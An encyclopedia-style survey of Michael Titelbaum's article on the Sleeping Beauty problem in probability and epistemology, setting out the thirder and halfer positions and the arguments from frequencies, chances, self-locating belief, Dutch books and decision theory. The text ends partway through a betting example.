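# Titelbaum's "Ten Reasons to Care About the Sleeping Beauty Problem"

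## The article, the puzzle and the three main answers

"Ten Reasons to Care about the Sleeping Beauty Problem" is a survey article by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, published in *Philosophy Compass* in 2013 (volume 8, pages 1003–1017). It discusses a puzzle in which researchers wake a woman, Beauty, either once or twice depending on the toss of a fair coin. When she wakes, she cannot remember whether they have woken her before. How confident should she be then that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2 and others 1/3. The puzzle first appeared in philosophy journals in 2000, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

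Titelbaum, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a Bayesian epistemologist, which means that he studies rational belief with the mathematics of probability. He came to the survey with a position of his own. In 2008 he had defended 1/3 in the *Philosophical Review*, and in 2012 he published an objection to one of the rival views. His book *Quitting Certainties*, a general theory of belief for people who forget things or lose track of the time, came out in the same year as the survey. The survey makes a different case: the puzzle attracts so much attention because it connects to many unresolved issues elsewhere in philosophy. The abstract names ten, in this order:

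1. Relative frequencies: whether confidence in a single event should match how often such events happen in a long run of cases.
2. Objective chances: how belief should follow a known physical probability, such as that of a fair coin.
3. The relation between self-locating and other information: whether learning where or when one is can bear on what the world is like.
4. Self-location and updating: how beliefs about the present moment should change as time passes.
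5. Dutch books: sets of bets, each acceptable by a person's own lights, that together guarantee a loss.
6. Accuracy arguments, which favour whatever degrees of belief come closest to the truth.
7. Memory loss: what someone should believe who has forgotten something, or may have.
8. Indifference principles, on which situations that one cannot tell apart deserve equal confidence.
9. Multiple universes: whether what we observe is evidence that other universes exist.
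10. Many-worlds quantum mechanics: what probability can mean if every possible outcome of a measurement occurs.

The puzzle and these topics bear on each other. A general principle about frequencies or bets implies an answer to the puzzle, and anyone who finds that answer absurd has a reason to doubt the principle.

### The puzzle and where it came from

The version that most philosophers use comes from Adam Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so a Tuesday waking feels exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows all of this before she falls asleep, and she is perfectly rational. When she first wakes,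 it is Monday, but she cannot tell. To what degree should she then believe that the coin lands heads? As Elga points out, the drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described.

Arnold Zuboff of University College London first formulated the puzzle, according to Closer to Truth's *Arnold Zuboff*. He worked on it in unpublished writing in the 1980s, using versions that ran over a large number of days. On one result of the toss, the subject was woken every day, and on the other, only once, on a day picked at random. Zuboff was interested in personal identity. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) argued, partly on grounds of probability, that all conscious beings are the same person. On the ordinary view, your existence was extremely improbable because it required one particular sperm cell to fertilize the egg in every generation of your ancestors, whereas on his view any conscious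 being would have been you.

In one of his illustrations, your mother wakes you to fetch a copy of *Huckleberry Finn*, which one of two aunts has located by telephoning the bookshop. The bold aunt would have asked for any copy in the shop. The shy one would have asked only about the book nearest the phone, which was very unlikely to be the right one. You would still be asleep if the call had failed, so being awake is strong evidence that the bold aunt made it. Beauty cannot reason in quite this way, because she was certain to wake at least once however the coin fell. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether any part of the inference still holds in her case.

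The economists Piccione and Rubinstein were the first to discuss the problem in print, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). The paper studies problems in which a single decision-maker forgets what she once knew or did, and Beauty's predicament is its fifth example. According to Elga, Piccione and Rubinstein gave reasons for two different answers and suspended judgment between them. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from Zuboff's unpublished work, named the problem after the fairy tale. Elga's five-page paper was the first to take a side without relying on arguments about bets, and most of the philosophical literature grew out of it.

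### Three terms from a supermarket

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), which Titelbaum wrote with Andy Egan, begins with this story. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and even a complete description of the shop from the outside would not have given him that belief. Self-locating beliefs, such as this one and "Today is Monday", are beliefs about who, where or when one is.

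Some invented numbers bring in the other two terms. Suppose Perry knows that twenty shoppers, himself included, have sugar in their carts and that exactly one sack is torn. A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true, and his credence that he is the messy shopper might reasonably start at 1/20. He then looks into sixteen of the other carts and finds every sack whole. Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for such a case. His new credence in a claim A, after learning some evidence E, should equal his old credence in A given E:

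new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) ÷ old credence in E

Here that is 1/20 divided by 4/20, or 1/4. He has removed the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaled up the rest in proportion.

Conditionalization has trouble with beliefs about the time, because once it has raised a claim to certainty, no later evidence can make that claim less certain. This is harmless for a claim like "lead has atomic number 82", whose truth does not change over time. But someone who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon would have to remain certain of it forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs some amendment or supplement for self-locating beliefs such as these, and describes half a dozen rival proposals. The philosopher David Lewis had guessed in 1979 that admitting self-locating beliefs into decision theory would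 change very little, but the Sleeping Beauty problem did much to overturn that view.

### The derivation of one third

On waking, Beauty is certain that she is in exactly one of three situations, which Elga labels as follows:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday

T1 and T2 belong to the same possible course of events and differ only in Beauty's position within it. P stands for the credences she ought to have at this moment. Heads is true only in H1, so P(H1) is the answer to the puzzle.

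Suppose first that she learns that the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is in T1 or T2. Nothing in her experience distinguishes the two, and every fact about the world that holds in one holds in the other, so she should split her credence evenly between them. Elga calls this indifference principle "highly restricted" because it compares only situations inside a single possible world. Some philosophers still reject it. Her credences after learning tails should equal her present credences conditional on tails, so P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), and therefore P(T1) = P(T2).

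Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers need the coin only to decide what to do on Tuesday, so they could toss it before first waking her or after Monday's waking is over. Elga holds that the choice should make no difference to her credence, and he supposes that they wait. If Beauty then knows that it is Monday, she knows that the fair coin has not yet been tossed, and her credence that it will land heads should be 1/2. So P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, which means that P(H1) = P(T1).

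All three credences are therefore equal. They must add up to 1, and each is 1/3.

The result is stranger than the derivation makes it look, because Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday morning even though she has learned nothing that rules out any possible course of events and the drug has not yet affected her memory. Elga's explanation is that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday it was irrelevant, because heads was as likely as tails whatever the time was. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday, so her overall credence is the weighted average 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

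This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle. In the weak form that Elga considers, anyone who is certain that they will have a particular credence tomorrow, with no new information or mental mishap in between, should have that credence today. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that her credence in heads will move to 1/3, yet she rightly keeps it at 1/2. Elga counts this as a counterexample to Reflection. A reader more confident in Reflection could instead treat the conflict as a reason to reject 1/3.

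### One half, and what follows on Monday

Lewis rejected this result in a 2001 reply. He argued that only new relevant evidence should change a credence, and that Beauty gains no evidence relevant to heads as against tails when she wakes, since she knew all along that she would wake and find herself in just this state. He concluded that her credence in heads, which was 1/2 on Sunday, should still be 1/2 on Monday morning. Elga had already described this reasoning as the obvious first answer to the puzzle. He grants that Beauty receives no new information in his sense of the term, but denies that a rational change of credence always requires some.

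Lewis agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence. Since he assigns 1/2 to heads, T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. Suppose the researchers now tell Beauty that it is Monday. This rules out T2. The remaining possibilities had a combined credence of 3/4, so conditionalization raises her credence in heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3.

This result is awkward because, if the researchers have waited to toss the coin, Beauty knows that it is fair and has not yet been tossed, but she is twice as confident of heads as of tails. Lewis accepted this consequence. His Principal Principle requires a person's credence to match the known objective chance unless she has inadmissible evidence, meaning information that bears on the outcome other than through its chance. He held that "it is Monday" is inadmissible evidence for Beauty, so her credence in heads need not be 1/2.

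A defender of 1/2 can reduce the awkwardness by dividing the tails credence unevenly, but can't eliminate it that way. Joel Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, notes that as long as Beauty gives any credence to its being Tuesday, her credence in heads given Monday must exceed 1/2. Learning that it is Monday rules out one way for the coin to have landed tails and no way for it to have landed heads, so under conditionalization it raises her credence in heads, by an amount that depends on how she divided the tails credence.

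Three attractive claims therefore cannot all be true: Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes, it is 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday, and she moves from the first credence to the second by conditionalizing. Thirders reject the first claim, and halfers who follow Lewis reject the second. A later group, the double halfers, accept the first two and reject the third.

| Credence in heads | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double halfer |
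|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After "it is Monday" | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Double halfers need to explain how Beauty should update if not by the usual rule. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, David Builes describes a rule that several of them share. Beauty starts from her credences before the experiment and conditionalizes only on the part of her evidence that is not self-locating. When she wakes, that part is the fact that the researchers wake her at some point. When they tell her it is Monday, it is the fact that she is awake on Monday. She was already certain of both facts before the experiment, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 throughout. The drawback is that learning "today is Monday" has no effect on her opinion of the coin, even though she did not know it a minute earlier.

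### Who holds which view

Thirders are the largest group in the literature. Builes lists eleven people who have published defences of the view, including Elga, Titelbaum, Cian Dorr, Christopher Hitchcock, Terence Horgan and Stalnaker, who named the puzzle. For the Lewisian position he cites Lewis and Darren Bradley. He and Pust both name Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham as double halfers, and Pust adds R. A. Briggs. Pust co-wrote one of the defences of 1/3 that Builes lists, but his later paper defends double halfers against the objection Titelbaum raised in 2012. Builes argues that double halfing is the right view for anyone who thinks that what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what they believed earlier.

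PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, surveyed professional philosophers in the autumn of 2020. One question, listed in its *Survey questions* (2020), was "woken once if heads, woken twice if tails, credence in heads on waking?" Of the roughly 430 who answered, 27.7 percent accepted or leaned toward one-third and 18.6 percent one-half. About 53 percent gave some other response, the highest such share for any of the survey's hundred questions. These figures leave out everyone who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it, probably a majority, since the survey typically put its more specialized questions to about 1,100 people. The poll also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of halfer, who differ only over what Beauty should think after she learns the day. The results support Builes's remark that 1/3 seems to be the most popular answer, but they fall well short of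 showing a settled majority.

### How later writers use the article

Later authors mostly cite the survey as a guide to the puzzle's connections with other topics. Pust answers the question of why anyone should care about the puzzle with a footnote referring readers to Titelbaum's ten reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the article for applications to indifference principles, quantum mechanics and the multiverse, the topics on Titelbaum's list furthest from the coin-toss puzzle itself. The summary on PhilPapers' *Sleeping Beauty* page gives much the same connections as Titelbaum's article but omits accuracy, memory loss and multiple universes.

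Builes makes more use of the article. He opens by crediting Titelbaum with the observation that self-locating belief is connected to frequencies, chances, Dutch books, accuracy and indifference. He then adds topics from other authors' work, including the measure problem in cosmology, which is how to assign probabilities across a very large or infinite universe, and an old dispute in metaphysics about the nature of time.

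## Arguments from frequency, chance and new evidence

The quickest argument for 1/3 is based on counting wakings. If researchers run the experiment 1,000 times, the coin will land heads about 500 times, producing about 500 wakings, and tails about 500 times, producing about 1,000 wakings. So about a third of all wakings follow heads. Beauty cannot tell one waking from another, so it seems her confidence that this one follows heads should be 1/3. Elga gave this argument in 2000 alongside his derivation from H1, T1 and T2.

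Halfers accept that about a third of wakings follow heads over many repetitions, but they question the relevance of this frequency, because the two wakings after tails come from a single toss and so are not independent trials. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), the physicist Jiaxuan Zhang compares the problem to a game that pays one unit for heads and two for tails. Over many rounds, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody concludes that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Zhang holds that Beauty should likewise divide the number of heads by the number of experiments, not the number of wakings.

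The share of wakings that follow heads still settles at 1/3 when the tails wakings always come in pairs, but this lack of independence casts doubt on whether wakings are the right things to count. Zhang discusses Berry Groisman's example of someone who tosses a coin repeatedly, adding one green ball to a box after heads and two red balls after tails. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of adding a green ball, but a person who later draws a ball from the box has about a 1/3 chance of drawing a green one. Groisman thinks Beauty's question resembles the draw, while Zhang thinks it resembles the toss.

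In *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, Burock (2022) calculates the expected share of Beauty's wakings that follow heads. If she goes through the experiment only once, the share is equally likely to be all or none, so the expected share is 1/2. With two runs it is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12. With three it is 31/80, and it approaches 1/3 only as the number of runs grows without limit. Burock concludes that the frequency argument gives thirders no clear support in the single-run case.

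The figures are correct, but they come from giving each experiment equal weight, so a two-run experiment with four wakings counts the same as one with two. A thirder would weight each experiment by its number of wakings and get 1/3 for any number of runs. Frequencies give an answer only after we decide which of these averages Beauty should care about, which is nearly the same question as the original dispute.

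### Chance and "today's coin"

Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credence to known chance, makes an exception for inadmissible evidence. Seeing the coin after it has landed provides clearly inadmissible evidence, because it changes one's opinion of the outcome but not of the coin's fairness. Harder cases are open to dispute because philosophers have no agreed general test of admissibility.

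Thirders have to say that Beauty gains inadmissible evidence when she wakes, because she knows the coin is fair yet her credence in heads is 1/3. They explain this by saying that she learns she is awake today, which rules out heads and Tuesday together. This is equivalent to learning that either the coin lands tails or today is Monday. Learning that at least one of two claims is true raises the probability of each claim, unless one was already certain of that claim or certain that at least one of the two was true. Lewisian halfers say that waking gives Beauty no inadmissible evidence, but that learning it is Monday does. Double halfers treat both as admissible, so on their view nothing Beauty learns about the day moves her credence away from the coin's chance.

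Titelbaum challenged this apparent advantage in 2012 with an objection that Pust sets out in detail. Suppose the researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday, whether or not Beauty is awake, and nothing depends on how it lands. Beauty wakes, unsure of the day, and considers the claim "today's coin lands heads". The claim is true if today is Monday and Monday's coin lands heads, or if today is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands heads. The halfer's figures below divide the credence that Monday's coin lands tails evenly between the two days.

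| Situation | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, and today's coin lands heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday, and today's coin lands tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, and today's coin lands heads | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Tuesday, and today's coin lands tails | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| **Total for "today's coin lands heads"** | **1/2** | **5/8** |

An uneven division would change the 5/8, but the total stays above 1/2 as long as Beauty has some credence that it is Tuesday. Lewisian halfers get the same result, but they already accept that Beauty's credence may differ from the known chance of a future toss. Double halfers adopted their position largely to avoid accepting this. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, quotes a passage in which Titelbaum imagines the experimenters putting the coin in Beauty's hand and offering to let her toss it herself; she would still have to consider heads more likely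 than tails.

Pust accepts the 5/8 but denies that it is a special problem for double halfers. He relies on Hans Reichenbach's rule that when a thing belongs to several categories with different chances, one should use the most specific category. If none is more specific than the others, the chances do not determine a credence. Today's toss is a toss of a fair coin, which suggests 1/2. But Beauty also knows that she is in a two-toss experiment, with a 1/2 chance that exactly one toss falls on a day when she is awake and that it lands heads. There is a 1/4 chance of two such tosses, one landing heads and the other tails, and a 1/4 chance that none lands heads. Her credence in "today's coin lands heads" would be 1, 1/2 and 0 in these cases, which averages to 5/8 when weighted by their chances. The first calculation starts from a kind of toss and the second from a kind of experiment. Neither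 kind is more specific than the other, so Pust concludes that known chances support the thirder's 1/2 no better than the halfer's 5/8.

Ackermans replies that the second calculation assumes the halfer's answer from the start. The claim that exactly one toss falls on a waking day and that it lands heads is true just in case Monday's coin lands heads, and a thirder's credence in that is 1/3. The thirder can also explain the difference between the two coins. Being awake today is evidence about Monday's coin, because heads on Monday would have kept Beauty asleep on Tuesday. It is no evidence about today's coin, because on Monday she wakes before the toss, and on Tuesday she wakes because of Monday's toss. A double halfer must say the opposite, that waking is admissible with respect to Monday's coin and inadmissible with respect to today's. Ackermans finds no argument for that combination.

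Pust could reply with his 2012 argument that nobody can conditionalize on essentially temporal claims such as "I am awake today". Ackermans answers that evidence can be relevant even if nobody acquires it as a separate step, as long as a person who had it should believe something different from a person who lacked it. This seems right as an account of relevance, and it leaves double halfers with an asymmetry to explain. But the answer depends on "I am awake today" being evidence about a coin, which many halfers deny.

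### Can the time be evidence about a coin?

That denial rests on a general principle that Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. Under this thesis, someone who learns only self-locating information should never change a credence in a claim that is not self-locating. The thesis has some appeal. Suppose a woman alone at home watches a film she knows by heart. As it plays, she learns only that it is now later, which seems no reason to revise her opinions about the rest of the world. Beauty, too, knew on Sunday exactly what waking would be like. Double halfers can appeal to the thesis, but Lewis cannot, because his Beauty raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns only that it is Monday.

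The 2013 survey similarly presents the halfer as arguing that all Beauty learns between Sunday night and Monday morning is that today is Monday or Tuesday. Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty’s Evidence*, quotes this and objects that Beauty also learns that she woke up today. Suppose a bystander stays awake on both days but has lost track of which day it is. When he sees Beauty wake, he gains evidence against heads, since she would certainly wake if the coin landed tails and might not if it landed heads. Beauty observes the same fact, so Russell thinks it should count as evidence against heads for her too.

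The bystander might instead have seen her sleep through the day, which would have been evidence for heads. Beauty could never have made that observation, and it seems suspicious that she can gain evidence against heads but not for it. Russell answers with the example of a man who wants to know if he is popular but not if he is unpopular, so he asks a friend to wake him during the night only if he is popular. If the friend wakes him, he learns that he is popular, and otherwise he sleeps on and learns nothing. Possible gains and losses in confidence have to balance only when the things a person might learn cover every possibility, which they don't for someone who might stay asleep.

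Titelbaum's counterexample to the thesis is the original Sleeping Beauty problem. To work out what Beauty's credence should be, he considers a variant in which her friend rolls a die. If the result is odd, the friend puts a red paper where she will see it on Monday and replaces it with a blue one on Tuesday. If the result is even, the friend reverses the order. Beauty, who knows about this arrangement, wakes and sees the red paper.

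She has now learned something that is not self-locating, namely that she wakes on the red-paper day. If the coin lands tails, this was certain to happen, because she wakes on both days. If it lands heads, it happens only when red is Monday's colour. On Sunday her credence was 1/2 in tails and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in heads with red on Monday. Conditionalizing gives

credence in heads = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

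The answer is the same for blue. The calculation uses the chances only to set her Sunday credences, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how she should divide her credence between the days.

A halfer may object that the papers change the problem. Titelbaum replies that after Beauty wakes but before she looks, she is in the same position with respect to the coin as in the original experiment. She is certain that she is about to see red or blue on this waking, but not both, and her credence in heads should be 1/3 on either supposition. Her credence should therefore be 1/3 before she looks, and also in the original experiment, where everything she learns on waking is self-locating.

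Zhang accepts a credence in heads of 1/3 after either colour but objects to combining the two results, arguing that red and blue overlap. If the coin lands tails, Beauty sees both papers during the experiment. Each colour has a probability of 3/4, and these add up to more than 1, so the colours are not exclusive alternatives. Zhang then uses Bayes' theorem to work back from the 3/4 to a credence in heads of 1/2.

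The objection is correct that "Beauty sees red at some point" and "Beauty sees blue at some point" can both be true. But Titelbaum's last step uses "the paper I am about to see is red" and "the paper I am about to see is blue", and exactly one of those is true on any waking. The backward calculation does not support a credence of 1/2 in heads, because its figure of 3/4 already assumes that heads has probability 1/2. Zhang's Beauty would also wake with a credence of 1/2 while knowing that seeing the paper, whatever its colour, will lower that credence to 1/3.

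A halfer does better to dispute the 1/3 itself. Darren Bradley does this by appealing to selection effects, the ways a method of observing limits what one could have observed. On his approach, the probability of seeing red is 1/2 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the colour is no evidence about the coin. Alastair Wilson's *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2012) argues that Bradley is wrong about Beauty's case, and that objective chance plays a larger part in the puzzle than philosophers have noticed.

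### Three repairs to conditionalization

The coloured papers also avoid a problem conditionalization has with claims whose truth changes over time. In one of Titelbaum's examples, Olga wakes to a clock blinking 6 a.m., a sign that it reset during the night. She goes back to sleep and wakes again when it is blinking 2 p.m. Under conditionalization, her credence that it is now afternoon should equal her earlier credence in that claim given "the clock now reads 2 p.m.". But at the first waking she was certain the clock did not read 2 p.m., so the formula divides by zero.

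The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the main repairs by comparing an earlier and a later self to two people in conversation. If Andy tells Mike "my pants are on fire", Mike should not come to believe that his own pants are on fire. Something similar goes wrong when a person carries yesterday's "it is raining today" unchanged into this morning. There are three families of repair:

- **Recentering** translates the belief. Thursday's credence that it rained yesterday should match Wednesday's credence that it is raining today, apart from any new evidence.
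- **Decentering** first updates credences in claims that are not self-locating, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and works out the self-locating ones from those. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham have proposed rules of this kind. Robert Stalnaker and Sarah Moss offer variants that use claims about a particular day, such as "it rains on that day".
- **Restriction** keeps conditionalization but limits its use to claims that the person is sure have not changed their truth-value in the meantime. This is Titelbaum's approach.

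Under his rule, Olga replaces "now" with "the second time I wake". Her credence that it is afternoon should equal her earlier credence that her second waking would be in the afternoon, given that the clock would then read 2 p.m. Beauty cannot replace "today" in this way when she first wakes, because she has no description she is sure picks out that day. In the coloured version she has one, "the red-paper day".

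Titelbaum also gives an argument that does not use the papers. Beauty knows what day it is on Sunday night, and again on Monday night after the researchers have told her. She has learned nothing else that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads should be the same at both times. But "today is Monday" keeps the same truth-value throughout Monday, so she may conditionalize on it when they tell her, and that raises her credence in heads. Her credence on Monday morning must therefore have been lower than on Sunday. This refutes the Relevance-Limiting Thesis if one accepts the updating rule, but it does not show that her Monday morning credence should be 1/3.

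Halpern's rule gives the double halfer's answer of 1/2 in the original puzzle and 1/3 when there are coloured papers. Titelbaum thinks this gap counts heavily against the rule, because ordinary life is full of details that have the same effect as the papers. Suppose that on each waking there is independently a 1 in 100 chance that a fly enters the room. The probability of at least one waking with a fly is then 0.01 if the coin lands heads and 0.0199 if it lands tails. If Beauty sees a fly, her credence in heads would drop from 1/2 to about 0.33.

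*Titelbaum’s Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* makes a similar complaint about Titelbaum's theory, arguing that a very slight change to the puzzle makes the theory deliver the halfer's answer. Choosing a family of rules does not always settle the answer either. Namjoong Kim and Wolfgang Schwarz both proposed recentering rules, but Kim defends 1/3 and Schwarz defends the Lewisian 1/2.

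### Beauty's dream

Ackermans returned to the puzzle in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (June 2026) with an argument meant to use only principles that Lewisian halfers already accept. In the argument's scenario, Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the researchers either wake her or leave her asleep. She knows that she is dreaming and can reason perfectly well, but she cannot tell which day it is because her last memory is of Sunday.

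While she dreams, nothing has given her evidence about the coin, because she would be dreaming however it landed. Her credence in heads is still 1/2. She also has to take seriously a possibility that waking will exclude, that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. If she considers the two days equally likely and unrelated to the coin, each of the four combinations gets 1/4. Then the researchers wake her. This rules out heads and Tuesday, and conditionalization gives

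credence in heads = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

The equal division affects only the exact figure. As long as the dreaming Beauty gives some credence to heads and Tuesday, her credence in heads and Monday is below 1/2, so her credence in heads after waking must also be below 1/2.

A double halfer can reject the last step, since double halfers do not let Beauty conditionalize on self-locating evidence such as "they are waking me today". Ackermans accepts that the argument does not refute them. Lewisian halfers can't easily do the same, because they let Beauty conditionalize on "it is Monday" a little later. They could say that the dreamer should be sure it is Monday, but then she would learn nothing new from the announcement of the day, and her credence would never rise to 2/3.

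Another option is to allow conditionalization only when a person could have learned the opposite. Beauty can learn that heads-and-Tuesday is false, by waking, but she can never learn that it is true. Ackermans tests this restriction on someone who knows only that it is some day in June. He will die in five seconds if a coin lands heads and today is not June 1. When he survives, ordinary conditionalization lowers his credence in heads to 1/31. The restricted rule, which would defend the Lewisian halfer's position, keeps it at 1/2, which would make him half confident that today is June 1.

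A halfer could still deny that conclusions about a Beauty who dreams apply to one who doesn't. The original puzzle doesn't exclude dreams, but a halfer could hold that 1/3 is right for a Beauty who has had one and 1/2 for a Beauty who hasn't. This means giving up the idea that people with the same relevant evidence should have the same range of permissible credences, because the memory of a dream is no evidence about a coin. The argument also depends on when the researchers use the drug. It fails in the version that Schwarz uses to defend 1/2, where they erase Monday's memories only if the coin lands tails. A Beauty dreaming on Tuesday after heads would then remember Monday's waking, so a dreamer without that memory could rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday before anyone woke her. In Elga's and Lewis's versions, the researchers erase Monday's memories however the coin lands.

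## Arguments from betting, accuracy and memory loss

Halfers and thirders disagree about what counts as evidence about the coin, so an argument that starts from evidence rarely moves anyone between the camps. Betting seems to offer a more neutral test. One works out which bets Beauty would accept at each credence and checks whether she loses money. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, against a Beauty who wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, set out his bets like this, in pounds:

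| | Sunday's bet | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | none | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

Every bet is at even odds, so a halfer thinks each one is fair, and a small bonus would give her a reason to accept. A thirder accepts Sunday's bet but not the bets offered when she wakes. To risk £10 on heads then, she would want winnings of £20, and with those winnings she would end up £5 ahead if the coin landed heads.

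A bookie who knows more than Beauty could take her money even if she is rational. Hitchcock therefore has the bookie take the drug and sleep and wake on the same schedule as her, which means offering the same bet each time. This requirement also rules out a simple Dutch book against thirders, in which the bookie tries to exploit the drop in a thirder's credence in heads by selling her one bet on Sunday and another on Monday only. If she knows the plan, she can infer from the second offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she declines.

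### Odds without matching credences

Bradley and Leitgeb agree that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but deny that her credence in heads should be 1/3. Suppose a fair coin has landed and a bookie offers you a bet on heads. All the money is real if the coin landed tails and forged if it landed heads, but neither of you can tell which. You should refuse the bet at any odds, because you could lose real money but win only forged money. Your credence in heads should still be 1/2.

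Another of their cases is closer to Beauty's. After tails, you receive two real offers of an even bet on heads. After heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate the other, in an order you don't know. You experience two offers either way, so you learn nothing about the coin. Any offer is equally likely to be the first after tails, the second after tails, the real one after heads or the hallucinated one. With a stake of *s*, the expected value of accepting is

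1/4 × (−*s* − *s* + *s* + 0) = −*s*/4

The bettor should refuse the bet, again while having a credence of 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that betting odds are no guide to credence when the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the bettor can't tell. The hallucination case becomes the same as Beauty's if she is unconscious instead of hallucinating and is given the drug.

A thirder can object to that replacement. The person who hallucinates has two experiences however the coin lands, but Beauty would sleep through Tuesday if it landed heads. If being awake rules out heads and Tuesday, the other three possibilities get 1/3 each. So the examples show that the odds alone don't determine the credence, but not what the credence is.

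Kai Draper and Joel Pust's 2008 Dutch book against Lewisian halfers avoids this difficulty, because Beauty makes one bet on Sunday and one on Monday however the coin lands. It exploits the rise in her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. For instance, on Sunday she might accept a bet that loses £12 on heads and wins £12 on tails. On Monday, she would then think it fair to win £8 on heads and lose £16 on tails, since 2/3 × 8 = 1/3 × 16. Together, the two bets lose her £4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

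Double halfers escape this book because their credence after the announcement is still 1/2. But *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives an example that causes trouble for a rule several of them share, which is to conditionalize only on evidence that is not self-locating. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and show her the first coin, then wake her on Tuesday and show her the second. She can't tell the coins apart. If she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

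The obvious answer is 1/2, as on Sunday. Under the rule, though, seeing heads rules out only the case where both coins land tails. The other three combinations get 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. Seeing tails would have the same effect. If the researchers then tell her the day, her credence goes back to 1/2 whichever day it is. She can foresee this change while she is awake with her memory intact, so the conflict with Reflection is harder to excuse than the thirder's.

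A halfer could instead treat the present waking as a random draw from all of Beauty's wakings in the actual world. She would then be certain to see heads if both coins landed heads and have a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one did, so her credence in a match would stay at 1/2. Conitzer notes that this repair creates other problems. If the researchers let her sleep on tails days, her credence in a match on a heads day becomes 1/3, even though she sees the same thing that day. In John Pittard's example, the same approach gives two people with the same information different credences, and a bookie could profit by trading with both.

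### Causal and evidential choices

Whether a halfer accepts Hitchcock's bets also depends on which decision theory she follows. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it would cause, while an evidential decision theorist judges it by what she should expect to happen given that she performs it, including things the act does not cause.

Beauty's two wakings after tails are exactly alike, so she can be nearly certain that she chooses the same way on both. Accepting a bet now is strong evidence that she accepts on the other day, though it does not cause her to. An evidential halfer therefore counts the possible loss after tails as £20. She values the bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −£5 and declines it. A causal halfer counts only the £10 at stake now and thinks the bet fair. The table gives the winnings on heads that each kind of Beauty considers fair for a £10 stake.

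| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | £10 | £20 |
| Thirder | £20 | £40 |

R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers. Both pairings lead to winnings of £20, the odds that avoid a Dutch book. An evidential thirder counts the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in the stakes. Briggs's Dutch book against her starts with a Sunday bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking it adds a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. She loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

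The evidential halfer doesn't do as well in every game. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) describes a three-sided coin that lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. We can picture Beauty waking once in a blue room after heads, once in a green room after tails, and once in each room after an edge. At every waking she chooses Left, which pays 3 unless the coin landed on its edge, or Right, which pays 2 only if it did. Always choosing Left has an expected payout of 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always choosing Right has an expected payout of 1/3 × 4 = 4/3.

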